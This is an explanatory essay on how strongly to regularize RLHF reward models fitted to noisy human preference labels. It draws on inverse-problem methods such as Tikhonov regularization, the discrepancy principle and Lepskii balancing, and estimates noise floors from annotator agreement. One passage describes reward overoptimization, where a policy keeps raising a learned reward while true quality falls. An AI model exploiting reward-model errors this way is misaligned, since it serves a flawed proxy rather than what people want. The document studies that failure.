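# How closely a reward model should fit noisy human preferences

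## What is being fitted, and what goes wrong when the fit is too close?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate answers and records which is better, and this record is called a preference label. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgments. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

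Developers collect preference labels because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The labels are noisy because annotators misread, get tired and differ in taste. A reward model learns from these labels to give preferred answers higher scores. It has to fit them closely enough to learn what people prefer, but if it fits every label, it also reproduces the mistakes.

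### Two stages and two settings

The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. It assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference in their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

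Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The model therefore includes noise. When the true gap is 1, about 27 labels in 100 favor the worse answer. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can show only the gaps between scores.

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) derives the objective that follows from this, which is to minimize the average log loss over all labels. The loss for each label is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

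In the second stage developers train the policy, meaning the language model that will answer users. They start from a reference policy, π_ref, and look for the policy π that maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's distribution over answers has moved from the old one, and the KL coefficient β sets the price of moving. For a fixed reward this problem has an exact solution, which Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, write out for a finite set of answers:

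π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If we call this distribution π*, we can rewrite the objective as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and their scores differ by 1. The trained policy then favors the higher-scored answer by about 2.7 to 1 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 when β = 0.1.

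There are thus two places to hold the process back. The fitting penalty λ acts in the first stage: training minimizes the log loss plus λ times some measure of size, such as the sum of the squared scores. The KL coefficient β acts in the second stage, after the scores have settled. The two overlap in one respect. Only the ratio r/β appears in the solution, so halving every score has exactly the same effect on the policy as doubling β, and a penalty that shrank all scores alike would be redundant. But a penalty during fitting can also shrink a gap that rests on one doubtful label more than a gap that rests on a thousand consistent ones. β cannot do this, because by the second stage each answer has a score and no record of how many labels stood behind it. (Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy straight from the labels, blurs the division.)

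### A fit with no penalty

An illustrative calculation, not a published result, shows what happens when λ is zero. Suppose there are a hundred prompts with two answers each, the true gap is 1 for every pair, one annotator labels each pair once, and the model is flexible enough to set each gap freely. For a fitted gap Δ in the direction of the label, the log loss is log(1 + e^(−Δ)). This loss has no minimum and keeps falling as Δ grows, so training increases every Δ for as long as it runs.

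| Fitted gap in the label's direction | Log loss on the training labels | Expected log loss on a fresh label for the same pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 3.93 |

At a gap of 10, the model reproduces all hundred labels almost perfectly, including the 27 or so that are wrong, and it predicts new labels far worse than a coin toss would. The best gap is 0.43, smaller than the true gap of 1, because two independent labels on the same pair agree only 61 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.43. A penalty of λ times the squared gap produces this value when λ is about 0.45. With only one label per pair, nothing in the data can correct the wrong labels, so the penalty only limits how much confidence the model places in each label.

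The problem is worse when some pairs of answers are compared far less often than others. Zhu and colleagues consider three answers with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, which is enough to estimate the gap between them well, but compare the first with the third only once. With probability 0.27, that single comparison favors the third answer, and the log-loss fit then puts the third answer's reward infinitely far above the first's. A policy with β close to zero then chooses the third answer and gets a true reward of 0.

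They prove that for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-answer problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted model's expected log loss exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount. In their construction, the third answer appears in one comparison on average. The chance that it appears in exactly one is about 0.37, and multiplying this by 0.27 gives about 0.1, which roughly matches the bound of 0.09. The theorem is consistent with the standard result that the fit converges to the true scores as data accumulate, because that result holds the pattern of comparisons fixed as their number grows. Here, the rare comparison gets rarer as the dataset grows.

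Ford showed in 1957 that finite scores exist only if, however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that beat some item in the other. An answer that has won its only comparison violates this condition, because no other answer has beaten it. Fang and colleagues list two remedies, a penalty on squared scores and a Bayesian prior, which have much the same effect.

A neural network does not set every score gap freely. It computes scores from shared features, so a label on one pair moves the scores of many others, and some of the noise averages out, though apparently not all of it. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on labels generated by a larger reward model, and the loss on held-out data began to rise after one or two passes through the training set. Labels are scarce for models that generate human movement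 from a description. *Exploring Text-to-Motion Generation with Human Preference* (2024) studies such models and reports a training loss that went to zero while the validation loss rose.

Lambert describes the common defense, which is to stop training after a single pass over the data. Zhu and colleagues offer a reason why stopping early works. If all scores start equal, one gradient step moves each score in proportion to the answer's wins minus its losses. In the three-answer example, the first answer has roughly 460 more wins than losses, while the third has a difference of only plus or minus one, so the first stays on top even when the third's only label is wrong. But the third answer now scores far above the second, whose true reward is the same, because the second had more chances to lose.

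### From a bad fit to a bad policy

Errors in the reward model matter because the second stage optimizes for high scores, even when they result from those errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that as training raises the learned reward, the true reward typically improves for a while and then often begins to fall. This later phase is called overoptimization. Researchers can observe it in a setup that Gao and colleagues devised, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human annotators, so the true reward of every answer can be checked. In the text-to-motion work, the overfitted reward led to policies that chose tokens to which the reference policy assigned very low probability.

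Lambert distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the policy gets better at earning the learned reward, but that reward no longer matches what people want. Overfitting the labels is one cause of this mismatch. Other causes would remain even with noiseless labels, such as a reward model too simple to represent the preferences, or annotators whose choices differ from those of later users. Zhu and colleagues trace overoptimization to the variance of the labels but allow that bias may also contribute. A well-chosen λ can therefore remove only the part of overoptimization that comes from fitting noise.

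### Recovering scores as an inverse problem

A similar difficulty arises in inverse problems, which involve inferring a hidden quantity from indirect measurements, as in medical imaging. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (Clason, 2020) gives Hadamard's definition of a well-posed problem: a solution exists, is unique, and depends continuously on the data. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Failing the third causes the most trouble, because small errors in the data then cause large errors in the solution.

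Clason gives the example of finding the slope of a measured curve. Adding a ripple only 0.001 high can change the slope by as much as 5 if the ripple oscillates fast enough. A ripple a thousand times lower and a thousand times faster still causes an error of 5. In linear problems, errors grow because the solution method splits the data into components and divides each by a singular value, a number that indicates how strongly the measurement responds to that component. Dividing by a singular value of 0.0001 turns an error of 0.001 into an error of 10. Regularization damps these divisions but introduces some distortion. There are rules for choosing the amount of damping, such as the discrepancy principle, which ties it to the size of the data error.

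Fitting scores to comparisons can fail all three of Hadamard's conditions. When an answer wins every comparison, no finite score minimizes the loss. Scores are never unique, because adding a constant to all of them leaves the loss unchanged. In the three-answer example, reversing one label out of 1,001 changes the gap between two scores from plus infinity to minus infinity.

Small numbers appear here too, as eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that summarizes which answers were compared with each other. Each eigenvalue shows how much the data reveal about one direction in which the scores could move. In the three-answer example, the eigenvalues are 0, about 1.5 and about 2,000. The zero corresponds to adding a constant to every score, and the 1.5 to moving the third answer's score relative to the other two, which a single label has to determine. *What Does Preference Learning Recover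 from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Its upper bound on the squared error in the score gaps is inversely proportional to a measure of connectivity, which amounts to the Laplacian's smallest eigenvalue above zero when each item has its own free score.

The analogy is loose in several ways that matter when borrowing the rules. Classical theory assumes one noisy measurement whose total error is at most some known δ. A reward model learns from many independent random samples. In *Learning from Examples as an Inverse Problem*, De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues (2005) point out that the nature of δ is then unclear, and they relate it to the number of examples. Preference labels are also yes-or-no, so if the true probability is 0.73, a label of 1 misses it by 0.27 and a label of 0 misses it by 0.73. Only averages over many labels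 have small errors. The size of the noise also varies from pair to pair. In *Optimal Rates for Regularization of Statistical Inverse Learning Problems*, Blanchard and Mücke (2016) allow for this in their analysis of least-squares methods, which suggests that a theory can handle random samples and uneven noise.

Strictly speaking, fitting a reward model with finitely many parameters may also be an ill-conditioned problem rather than an ill-posed one. De Vito and colleagues explain that in finite dimensions, a unique solution to a linear problem always depends continuously on the data. The solution can still be so sensitive to the data that regularization is necessary, so the distinction makes little practical difference.

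A more serious difference is what counts as success. In learning theory, success usually means predicting well on new samples from the same source, while in the theory of inverse problems it means recovering the hidden quantity itself, which is harder. Blanchard and Mücke derive the best achievable convergence rates for both. For one intermediate choice of their smoothness and ill-posedness parameters, a hundred times more data cuts the prediction error by a factor of 6.3 and the reconstruction error by only 2.5. A reward model would face the easier task if it only had to predict labels on familiar kinds of pairs, but it is used to score answers unlike those that annotators compared.

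Pukdee and colleagues measured how much accuracy reward models lose when the test data differs modestly from the training data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs ranked 82 percent of test pairs correctly. Two models trained on safety-related comparisons, which had low connectivity to the test data, ranked 74 and 75 percent correctly. Connectivity did not fully predict accuracy, since the fourth dataset, SHP, had the highest connectivity of all but reached 78 percent. A policy in training moves further from the reward model's training data than these tests do, because it generates its own answers and weights each by exp(r/β). If the reward model scores some unfamiliar kind of answer too high by 2, then at β = 0.1 the odds of that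 answer rise by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million.

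## How do inverse-problem rules choose the strength of regularization?

The rules for choosing the amount of damping are best understood for linear problems. There, an unknown vector x produces measurements through a known matrix A, and the measurements contain errors:

y = Ax + noise

*Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) gives the example of X-ray tomography, where x holds the density of a body at each point and y holds the energy that beams lose along different lines through it. The noise level δ is the length of the noise vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) or an upper bound on it. For preferences, x would hold the scores and Ax the gaps between them, although the logistic function makes the real problem nonlinear.

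### Tikhonov regularization and its two errors

In 1963 Andrei Tikhonov proposed choosing the x that minimizes

‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x‖²

The first term is the squared residual, and the second is a fitting penalty like the one for reward models, weighted by λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives (AᵀA + λI)x = Aᵀy, a system of linear equations that a computer can solve without computing singular values.

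The singular values do show what the penalty does. Where plain inversion divides a component of the data by its singular value a, Tikhonov regularization multiplies it by a/(a² + λ). If a² is much larger than λ, this is almost the same as dividing by a. If a² is much smaller than λ, the multiplier is close to a/λ, so a poorly measured direction contributes little to the estimate. The error in each direction is then

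−λ/(a² + λ) × true component + a/(a² + λ) × noise

The part that contains the true component is the bias. It is zero when λ is zero and grows with λ until the penalty removes the whole component. The part that contains the noise shrinks as λ grows, so choosing λ means trading bias against noise. The noise is multiplied by at most 1/(2√λ), however small the singular value.

In an invented example with two unknowns, the singular values are 1 and 0.1 and the true solution is (1, 0.2), so noise-free measurements would be (1, 0.02). Adding noise of (0.05, −0.05) changes them to (1.05, −0.03), and the noise norm δ is 0.071.

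| λ | Estimate | Residual | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.05, −0.30) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | (1.04, −0.15) | 0.018 | 0.35 |
| 0.067 | (0.98, −0.04) | 0.071 | 0.24 |
| 0.11 | (0.95, −0.025) | 0.108 | 0.23 |
| 1 | (0.525, −0.003) | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Plain inversion fits the data perfectly but gets the second unknown badly wrong, because it multiplies an error of −0.05 by ten. With λ at 0.067, the noise contributes only −0.07 to the second unknown instead of −0.50, but regularization adds a bias of −0.17. With λ at 1, the bias makes the estimate slightly worse than it would be without regularization.

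No value of λ recovers the 0.2, because the noise in that direction is larger than the signal and has reversed its sign. A penalty can at best keep the estimate near zero. The error is smallest near λ = 0.11, but finding that value requires knowing the true signal, so a usable rule has to approximate this λ from other information.

### What a rule is allowed to know

Clason sorts the rules by the information they use to set λ. A priori rules use δ but not the measurements y, and usually also assume something about how smooth the truth is. A posteriori rules use both δ and y. Heuristic rules use only y, and a theorem called the Bakushinskii veto shows that no such rule can guarantee worst-case convergence when the problem is ill-posed.

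For the estimate to approach the truth as the noise vanishes, an a priori rule must make λ go to zero, but slowly enough that the amplified noise vanishes too. If λ doesn't go to zero, some bias will remain. For Tikhonov regularization, λ = δ satisfies both conditions, because the amplified noise is at most δ/(2√δ), or √δ/2. Setting λ = δ² fails in general, because the bound on the amplified noise stays at 1/2 however accurate the measurements become.

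These conditions describe a limit and give little guidance for a single dataset. In the example, λ = δ happens to work well and gives an error of 0.24. But recording the same measurements in units ten times smaller makes every entry of A, y and the noise ten times larger. The rule λ = δ then has the same effect as λ = 0.007 had in the old units, and the error rises to 0.38.

Predicting how fast the error falls depends on an assumption about the true x, called a source condition. It requires that the component of x in a direction with singular value a equal a^ν times the same component of some vector w of length at most ρ. A large ν means that x is smooth, in the sense that it lies mostly in directions that the measurements reveal well. The true x in the example satisfies the condition for ν = 1 with w = (1, 2), but for ν = 2 it needs w = (1, 20), so it is not very smooth.

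Under this condition, no method can guarantee a worst-case error that shrinks faster than

δ^(ν/(ν+1)) × ρ^(1/(ν+1))

Tikhonov regularization achieves this rate for ν up to 2 if λ is proportional to (δ/ρ)^(2/(ν+1)), but ν and ρ are usually unknown. If δ is 0.001 and ρ is 1, λ would be about 0.001 for ν = 1 and about 0.01 for ν = 2. Dropping the assumption doesn't solve the problem, because Clason proves that convergence can then be arbitrarily slow.

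### The discrepancy principle

Morozov's discrepancy principle replaces the assumption about smoothness with a check against the data. Since y = Ax + noise, even the true x has a residual, and its size is exactly the size of the noise. An estimate with a smaller residual must have fit some of the noise, so there is no reason to push the residual below the noise level δ.

Many values of λ may keep the residual near or below δ. The principle selects the largest of them, since a larger λ amplifies less noise:

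choose the largest λ for which ‖Ax_λ − y‖ ≤ τδ

Here x_λ is the estimate for that λ, and τ is a safety factor slightly above one. One starts with a large λ, solves for x_λ, computes the residual, and reduces λ by a fixed factor until the residual first falls to τδ or below. This works because the residual never rises as λ falls. *Analysis of the discrepancy principle for Tikhonov regularization* (Klinkhammer and Plato, 2022) adds a rule for very noisy data, which keeps the initial guess as the final estimate if it already fits the measurements to within the tolerance.

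In the example, the two components of the residual are 1.05λ/(1 + λ) and 0.03λ/(0.01 + λ) in absolute value. With τ set to 1 for simplicity, their squares must sum to 0.071², or 0.005, which gives λ ≈ 0.067. The estimate is (0.98, −0.04), and the error falls from 0.50 to 0.24, close to the best achievable 0.23. Changing the units makes no difference here, because the residual and δ change together.

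One reason for a safety factor is that δ is rarely known exactly. In the example, using half the correct δ gives λ = 0.027 and an error of 0.28, while using twice the correct δ gives λ = 0.152 and an error of 0.24. Overstating the noise leads to a smaller error here than understating it, though the reverse could be true if the signal were stronger in the poorly measured direction.

There is also a mathematical reason for setting τ above 1, which applies even when δ is exact. Suppose the principle has selected some λ. Doubling it would give a residual above τδ, since the selected value was the largest that passed. That residual comes from the misfit that the penalty would cause even with perfect measurements, and from the noise that the estimate leaves unfitted, which is at most δ. The misfit from the penalty must therefore exceed (τ − 1)δ. A weak penalty could not cause that much misfit,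 so λ has a lower limit, which in turn limits the noise multiplier 1/(2√λ).

With τ = 1, the argument shows only that the misfit is above zero, which is true of almost any penalty. Klinkhammer and Plato use the same step for nonlinear problems, and their lower limit on λ contains a positive power of τ − 1, so it goes to zero as τ approaches one. The residual at the selected λ is at most τδ, so the misfit that the penalty causes also has an upper limit, (τ + 1)δ, which bounds the bias.

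The principle can fail if no x could produce part of y. Suppose the example had a third measurement that read 0.2 and did not depend on x. The residual could never fall below 0.2, so reducing λ would never satisfy the test. Clason excludes this case by assuming that the model can approximate any data. That is a strong assumption for a reward model, because a model too simple to express people's preferences would leave a large residual even without noise.

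### How good the guarantee is

For Tikhonov regularization, the discrepancy principle achieves the best possible rate for every ν up to 1 and doesn't require knowing ν or ρ. At ν = 1 the error shrinks like √δ, so reducing the noise by a factor of 100 reduces the error by a factor of 10.

The rate stops improving once the true x is smooth enough, an effect called saturation. Tikhonov regularization on its own saturates at ν = 2, where the error shrinks like δ^(2/3). Clason proves that no a priori rule can do better unless the true x is zero. With the discrepancy principle, Tikhonov regularization saturates earlier, at ν = 1. If the true x is smooth enough, a hundredfold reduction in noise could cut the error by a factor of about 22 with a well-chosen λ, but the discrepancy principle guarantees only a factor of 10.

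The example shows where this loss comes from. The direction with singular value 1 accounts for 0.066 of the total residual of 0.071, even though noise posed little risk there. In a well-measured direction, the residual is roughly proportional to λ, so holding it near δ keeps λ roughly proportional to δ. The amplified noise can then be as large as about √δ. If the truth is smooth, a stronger penalty, of order δ^(2/3), would be acceptable, but the residual would be too large to pass the test, so saturation in this setting means that the penalty is too weak.

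Other forms of regularization avoid the problem. Truncated singular value decomposition, also called spectral cut-off, inverts the directions with the largest singular values exactly and ignores the rest. In the example, dropping the second direction leaves a residual of 0.03, which passes the test, while dropping both leaves 1.05, which fails. The principle therefore keeps only the first direction, giving an estimate of (1.05, 0) with an error of 0.21.

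Stopping an iterative fit early works in a similar way. Landweber iteration starts from x = 0 and repeatedly takes a gradient step to reduce the squared residual, and the number of steps takes the place of 1/λ. Under the discrepancy principle, the iteration stops as soon as the residual reaches τδ. Checking this requires no extra computation because each step already computes the residual. Clason shows that this combination achieves the best rate for every ν. He also proves that as long as the residual is above 2δ, the next step brings the estimate closer to the truth.

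With a step size of 0.5 and τ = 1.1, the iteration in the example stops after four steps at about (0.98, −0.006), an error of 0.21. By then it has nearly finished fitting the well-measured direction and has barely started on the other. After a thousand steps the error is back at 0.50. Early stopping helps because the iteration fits the well-measured direction first, and the user can judge roughly when to stop from the residual.

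### Random noise and many measurements

The guarantees so far hold for any noise vector no longer than δ, including the most harmful one. Random noise is usually less harmful, but its length depends on the number of measurements. If each of m measurements has an independent error with standard deviation ε, the noise vector is typically about √m × ε long. For two measurements with ε = 0.05, this gives the 0.071 used in the example. In an idealized problem with infinitely many measurements, the length is infinite. Jahn (2022) explains in *A Probabilistic Oracle Inequality and Quantification of Uncertainty* that the classical principle cannot then be applied at all.

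The test can fail even with a finite number of measurements, if that number is large. Suppose there are 10,000 measurements in the singular directions, with ε = 1, and the only signal is a component of size 10 in the fifth direction, which is ten times the standard deviation of the noise. The squared length of the noise is about 10,000, and the signal adds 100. With τ = 1.1, the test accepts any squared residual up to 12,100, so an estimate of zero passes and the signal is lost. Setting τ = 1 does not reliably help, because the squared length of Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 141, which is more than the signal adds. A test on the total residual can thus miss a signal that would be obvious if its direction were examined separately, and datasets of preference labels are large enough for this to matter.

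Jahn studies a modified discrepancy principle that addresses this for spectral cut-off. It applies the test to the first direction alone, then to the first two, the first three and so on, each time with a tolerance suited to the number of directions included. It keeps the largest number of directions that any of these tests requires. In the calculation above, the test on the first five directions allows a squared residual of only about 6, so it detects the signal of 100.

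He proves that, with high probability, the modified rule's error in predicting the noiseless measurements is within a constant factor of the smallest error any cut-off could achieve, provided that the signal is large enough relative to the noise. Such results are called oracle inequalities because they compare a rule with the best choice someone could make if they knew the true signal.

The result for the error in x itself is weaker because the bound contains an extra term that may dominate. The discrepancy principle targets the best cut-off for predicting y, which never keeps more directions than the best cut-off for recovering x. With spectral cut-off, the principle therefore risks regularizing too much, the opposite of what happens with Tikhonov regularization when the truth is very smooth. If the singular values decline only as a power of their position in the list, the extra term does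 no serious harm, and Jahn recovers a full oracle inequality for x.

### Lepskii's balancing principle

The main alternative that uses δ compares estimates with each other rather than with the data. Lepskii introduced the idea in 1991. *Empirical Risk Minimization as Parameter Choice Rule for General Linear Regularization Methods* (2017) credits its development for statistical inverse problems to work in 2005 and 2006 by Bauer and Hohage, by Mathé, and by Mathé and Pereverzev.

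The bias in an estimate depends on the unknown truth, but the amplified noise has a bound that can be computed from δ and λ. For Tikhonov regularization, this bound is δ/(2√λ). The method compares estimates for a series of increasing penalties. If two estimates are further apart than noise alone could put them, the excess must come from bias, and the larger penalty is too strong. The method selects the largest penalty whose estimate still agrees, within the noise bounds, with the estimates from all smaller ones.

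In the two-unknown example, suppose each penalty is four times the one before. Noise alone can separate two estimates by at most the sum of their noise bounds, which is less than twice the bound for the weaker penalty. The allowed distance can therefore be set at twice the weaker penalty's bound.

| λ | Estimate | Bound on the amplified noise | Distance from the previous estimate | Allowed distance |
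|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (1.04, −0.15) | 0.35 | – | – |
| 0.04 | (1.01, −0.06) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| 0.16 | (0.91, −0.02) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.64 | (0.64, −0.005) | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The estimate for λ = 0.16 also agrees with the one for 0.01, so it passes. The estimate for 0.64 has moved by 0.27, but noise could account for at most 0.18, so the principle selects 0.16. The error is 0.24, the same to two decimals as with the discrepancy principle, though the selected penalty is more than twice as strong.

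Werner and Hohage (2018), in *Convergence rates in expectation for Tikhonov-type regularization of Inverse Problems*, apply this principle to images built from photon counts, and their analysis includes an oracle inequality. With a squared penalty and a spacing factor of four, the error is at most six times the smallest combined bound on bias and noise anywhere in the series. The result doesn't require knowing the smoothness, but the guaranteed rate is slower than for a rule that does know it, as if the noise were larger by a factor of ln t, where t is the exposure time. For t = 1,000,000, that factor is about 14. They note that in some problems no method can avoid a logarithmic loss of this kind.

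The principle is also sensitive to the limit on the distance. If the allowed distances in the table were twice as large, λ = 0.64 would pass and the error would be 0.41. *Applying Lepskij-Balancing in Practice* (2010) points out that the constant that sets this limit in the known proofs depends on the noise level, which may be unknown.

Jahn gives an example in which no fixed constant works. The singular values shrink exponentially, the truth is zero and the noise is Gaussian. For any fixed constant, the probability that the error is at least 1 does not fall to zero as the noise vanishes. This probability is small, about 0.7 percent for a constant just above one and less for larger constants, but it means the method does not converge. The usual remedy is to let the constant grow slowly as δ shrinks.

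Jahn also shows that his modified discrepancy principle and Lepskii's original method select exactly the same cut-off if A is the identity, so that y is x plus noise. The two principles differ when A amplifies errors. The balancing principle measures distances between estimates of x, the quantity of interest, but random errors in those estimates are harder to bound because a single poorly measured direction can dominate them. Noise is more predictable in the data, where the discrepancy principle measures distances.

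Blanchard, Mathé and Mücke (2019), in *Lepskiĭ Principle in Supervised Learning*, combine both kinds of distance in a version of balancing for kernel methods, and prove that it attains the best rates for predicting new data and for recovering the underlying function. One drawback of balancing is its computing time, since it needs a series of estimates. Bauer (2010), in *Parameter Choice by Fast Balancing*, offers a faster variant for Tikhonov regularization and proves that it works under minor conditions on the solution.

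The case for balancing is strongest when the expected residual of the true solution is unknown. Werner and Hohage measure the fit to photon counts by a log-likelihood. The expected value of this measure is nonzero even for the true image, and it depends on that unknown image. They therefore see no obvious way to apply the discrepancy principle. Balancing can still be used because it needs only a bound on the effect of the noise. The log loss of a reward model raises the same problem, since the loss of the true scores depends on how evenly people's preferences are divided.

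## What is the noise level of a set of yes-or-no preferences?

In the linear problems, the noise was a separate term added to Ax, and its size did not depend on x. Yes-or-no preferences have no separate noise term, and the size of their noise depends on the probability p that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B. If a label is 1 when it favors A and 0 when it favors B, it equals p plus an error, which is 1 − p with probability p and −p otherwise. The error averages zero and has variance p(1 − p).

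This variance depends only on p, which the reward model has to estimate. When two answers have equal scores, p is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. A score gap of 1 gives a variance of 0.197, and a gap of 3 gives 0.045. Knowing a pair's noise level would therefore tell you how decisively people prefer one answer to the other, but not which one they prefer.

The same quantity appears in the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and the 0-or-1 labels. If a model predicts q for a pair whose true probability is p, its expected Brier score on a fresh label is

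(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on the model. A model that predicted every p exactly would still score the average of p(1 − p), which is the noise floor. For n labels, the squared length of the noise vector is about n times the floor, so we can calculate the δ for the discrepancy principle from the floor. Expected log loss is also the sum of two terms, the KL divergence of the true probabilities from the predicted ones and the entropy of the label, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The noise floor for log loss is the average entropy.

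The noise level has to be estimated from something other than the fitted model, because putting the model's own predictions into q(1 − q) can let a useless fit pass the test. Suppose the fitting penalty is so strong that all scores are equal and every prediction is 0.5. The implied noise floor is then 0.25. The model's Brier score is also exactly 0.25, whatever the labels are, because every label differs from 0.5 by 0.5. The discrepancy principle selects the largest λ that passes the test, so it would select an infinite penalty and the model would learn nothing. Log loss has the same flaw, since the implied floor and the model's loss are both 0.693.

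### The same difficulty with photon counts

Researchers who restore images from photon counts have faced this problem for longer. A pixel that receives m photons on average records a Poisson-distributed count, whose variance is also m. The noise therefore depends on the image they want to recover.

Di Serafino and Pragliola (2022), in *Automatic parameter selection for the TGV regularizer in image restoration*, measure the misfit between an observed count b and a predicted mean m by a version of the KL divergence:

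m − b ln m + b ln b − b

By analogy with Morozov's rule, the total misfit should equal its expected value for the true image. That value has no simple formula and depends on the unknown m at every pixel. The usual substitute, which comes from cutting off a series expansion, is 1/2 per pixel, or n/2 for an image of n pixels. The 1/2 makes sense for bright pixels because, when counts are large, the misfit is close to (b − m)²/(2m) and the average of (b − m)² is m.

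The approximation fails in dark pixels. A pixel's exact expected misfit is about 0.51 for a mean of 10 photons and 0.57 for a mean of 1, but only 0.24 for a mean of 0.1 and 0.05 for a mean of 0.01. If most of an image is that dark, n/2 is several times the actual noise level, and the rule leads to too strong a penalty. Di Serafino and Pragliola acknowledge that the rule restores such images poorly, but they use it partly because, for a broad class of penalties, provably only one regularization strength satisfies it.

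A more accurate target loses that guarantee. In *Whiteness-based parameter selection for Poisson data in variational image processing*, Bevilacqua, Lanza and colleagues (2022) describe their earlier rule, which simulates the expected misfit and fits a curve to the results, so the target changes with the regularization strength. The rule performed very well in experiments, but several strengths could satisfy it when many pixels recorded zero photons. The preference calculation above is an extreme case of a target that changes with the fit, since a model that has learned nothing always meets it. Their newer rule has no target and instead chooses the strength that leaves the rescaled residuals as uncorrelated as possible. It outperformed both discrepancy rules in most of their tests.

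The value of 1/2 carries over to preferences only if each pair has many labels. For a pair with k labels, the corresponding misfit is k times the KL divergence of the observed share of votes from p, and its expected value approaches 1/2 as k grows. With three labels, the expected misfit is 0.65 for a pair with p = 0.5 and 0.32 for a pair with p = 0.95. With one label, it equals the entropy of the label, which ranges from 0 to 0.693 depending on p.

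### Two labels on the same pair

Preference data do have one advantage over a photograph of a distant galaxy, which is that a second person can judge the same pair. If two labels are independent and share the same p, they disagree when the first favors A and the second favors B, or the reverse. The probability of this is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

If a labeler prefers the first response in a pair with probability p, two independent labels of that pair disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one label. Half the disagreement rate across all pairs therefore estimates the Brier noise floor. This estimate doesn't require a reward model, the Bradley-Terry assumption or knowledge of how p varies between pairs.

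| True p | Chance that two labels disagree | Brier noise floor | Log-loss noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.197 | 0.58 |
| 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.141 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.048 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The identity is a case of the general fact that half the expected squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution equals their variance. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) cites two related uses of it. Lahlou and colleagues (2021) train a model to predict the squared difference between two numerical outcomes, and Narimatsu and colleagues (2023) use annotator agreement to measure irreducible uncertainty across a population.

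Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain why one label per item is not enough. In their example, a model predicts a 50 percent chance that a patient needs a cast for each of a large group of X-rays. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly require a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which is which. With one doctor's opinion per scan, both cases produce an even mix of yes and no. With two opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on half the scans in the first case and on none in the second.

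They prove that k labels per item are enough to recover the first k moments of p within such a group, meaning the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ. The Brier floor is the average of p minus the average of p², so two labels per item are enough to recover it.

### What 71.4 percent agreement implies

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues collected 5,651 comparisons of long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each pair, and any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time. The paper doesn't report a noise floor, but we can calculate it with the identity. The disagreement rate is 28.6 percent, so the Brier noise floor is half that, or 0.143, compared with 0.25 for coin flips.

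The paper also reports that all three experts agreed on 57.8 percent of pairs, which allows a check on the earlier estimate. Three independent labels are unanimous with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p), which gives a floor of 0.141. If every pair had exactly three labels, the two estimates would be identical apart from rounding, so the small difference may come from pairs that received a fourth label.

The paper also reports Fleiss' kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. When chance agreement is 50 percent, the noise floor is (1 − kappa)/4. The overall kappa of 0.428 gives 0.143 again. The kappas for separate topics give floors of about 0.124 for law and regulation, 0.131 for science and technology, 0.157 for daily life and 0.163 for the arts. Because the noise varies by topic, a model could pass a test on the total residual while underfitting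 the legal questions and overfitting the artistic ones.

These floors are specific to one dataset and the way it was collected. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, which raises the floor because the choices were closer than they would be for random pairs. They also lowered the floor by requiring annotators to pass a calibration round on 20 practice pairs, sending low-confidence pairs back for new labels, and discarding pairs that still had no majority after a fourth opinion.

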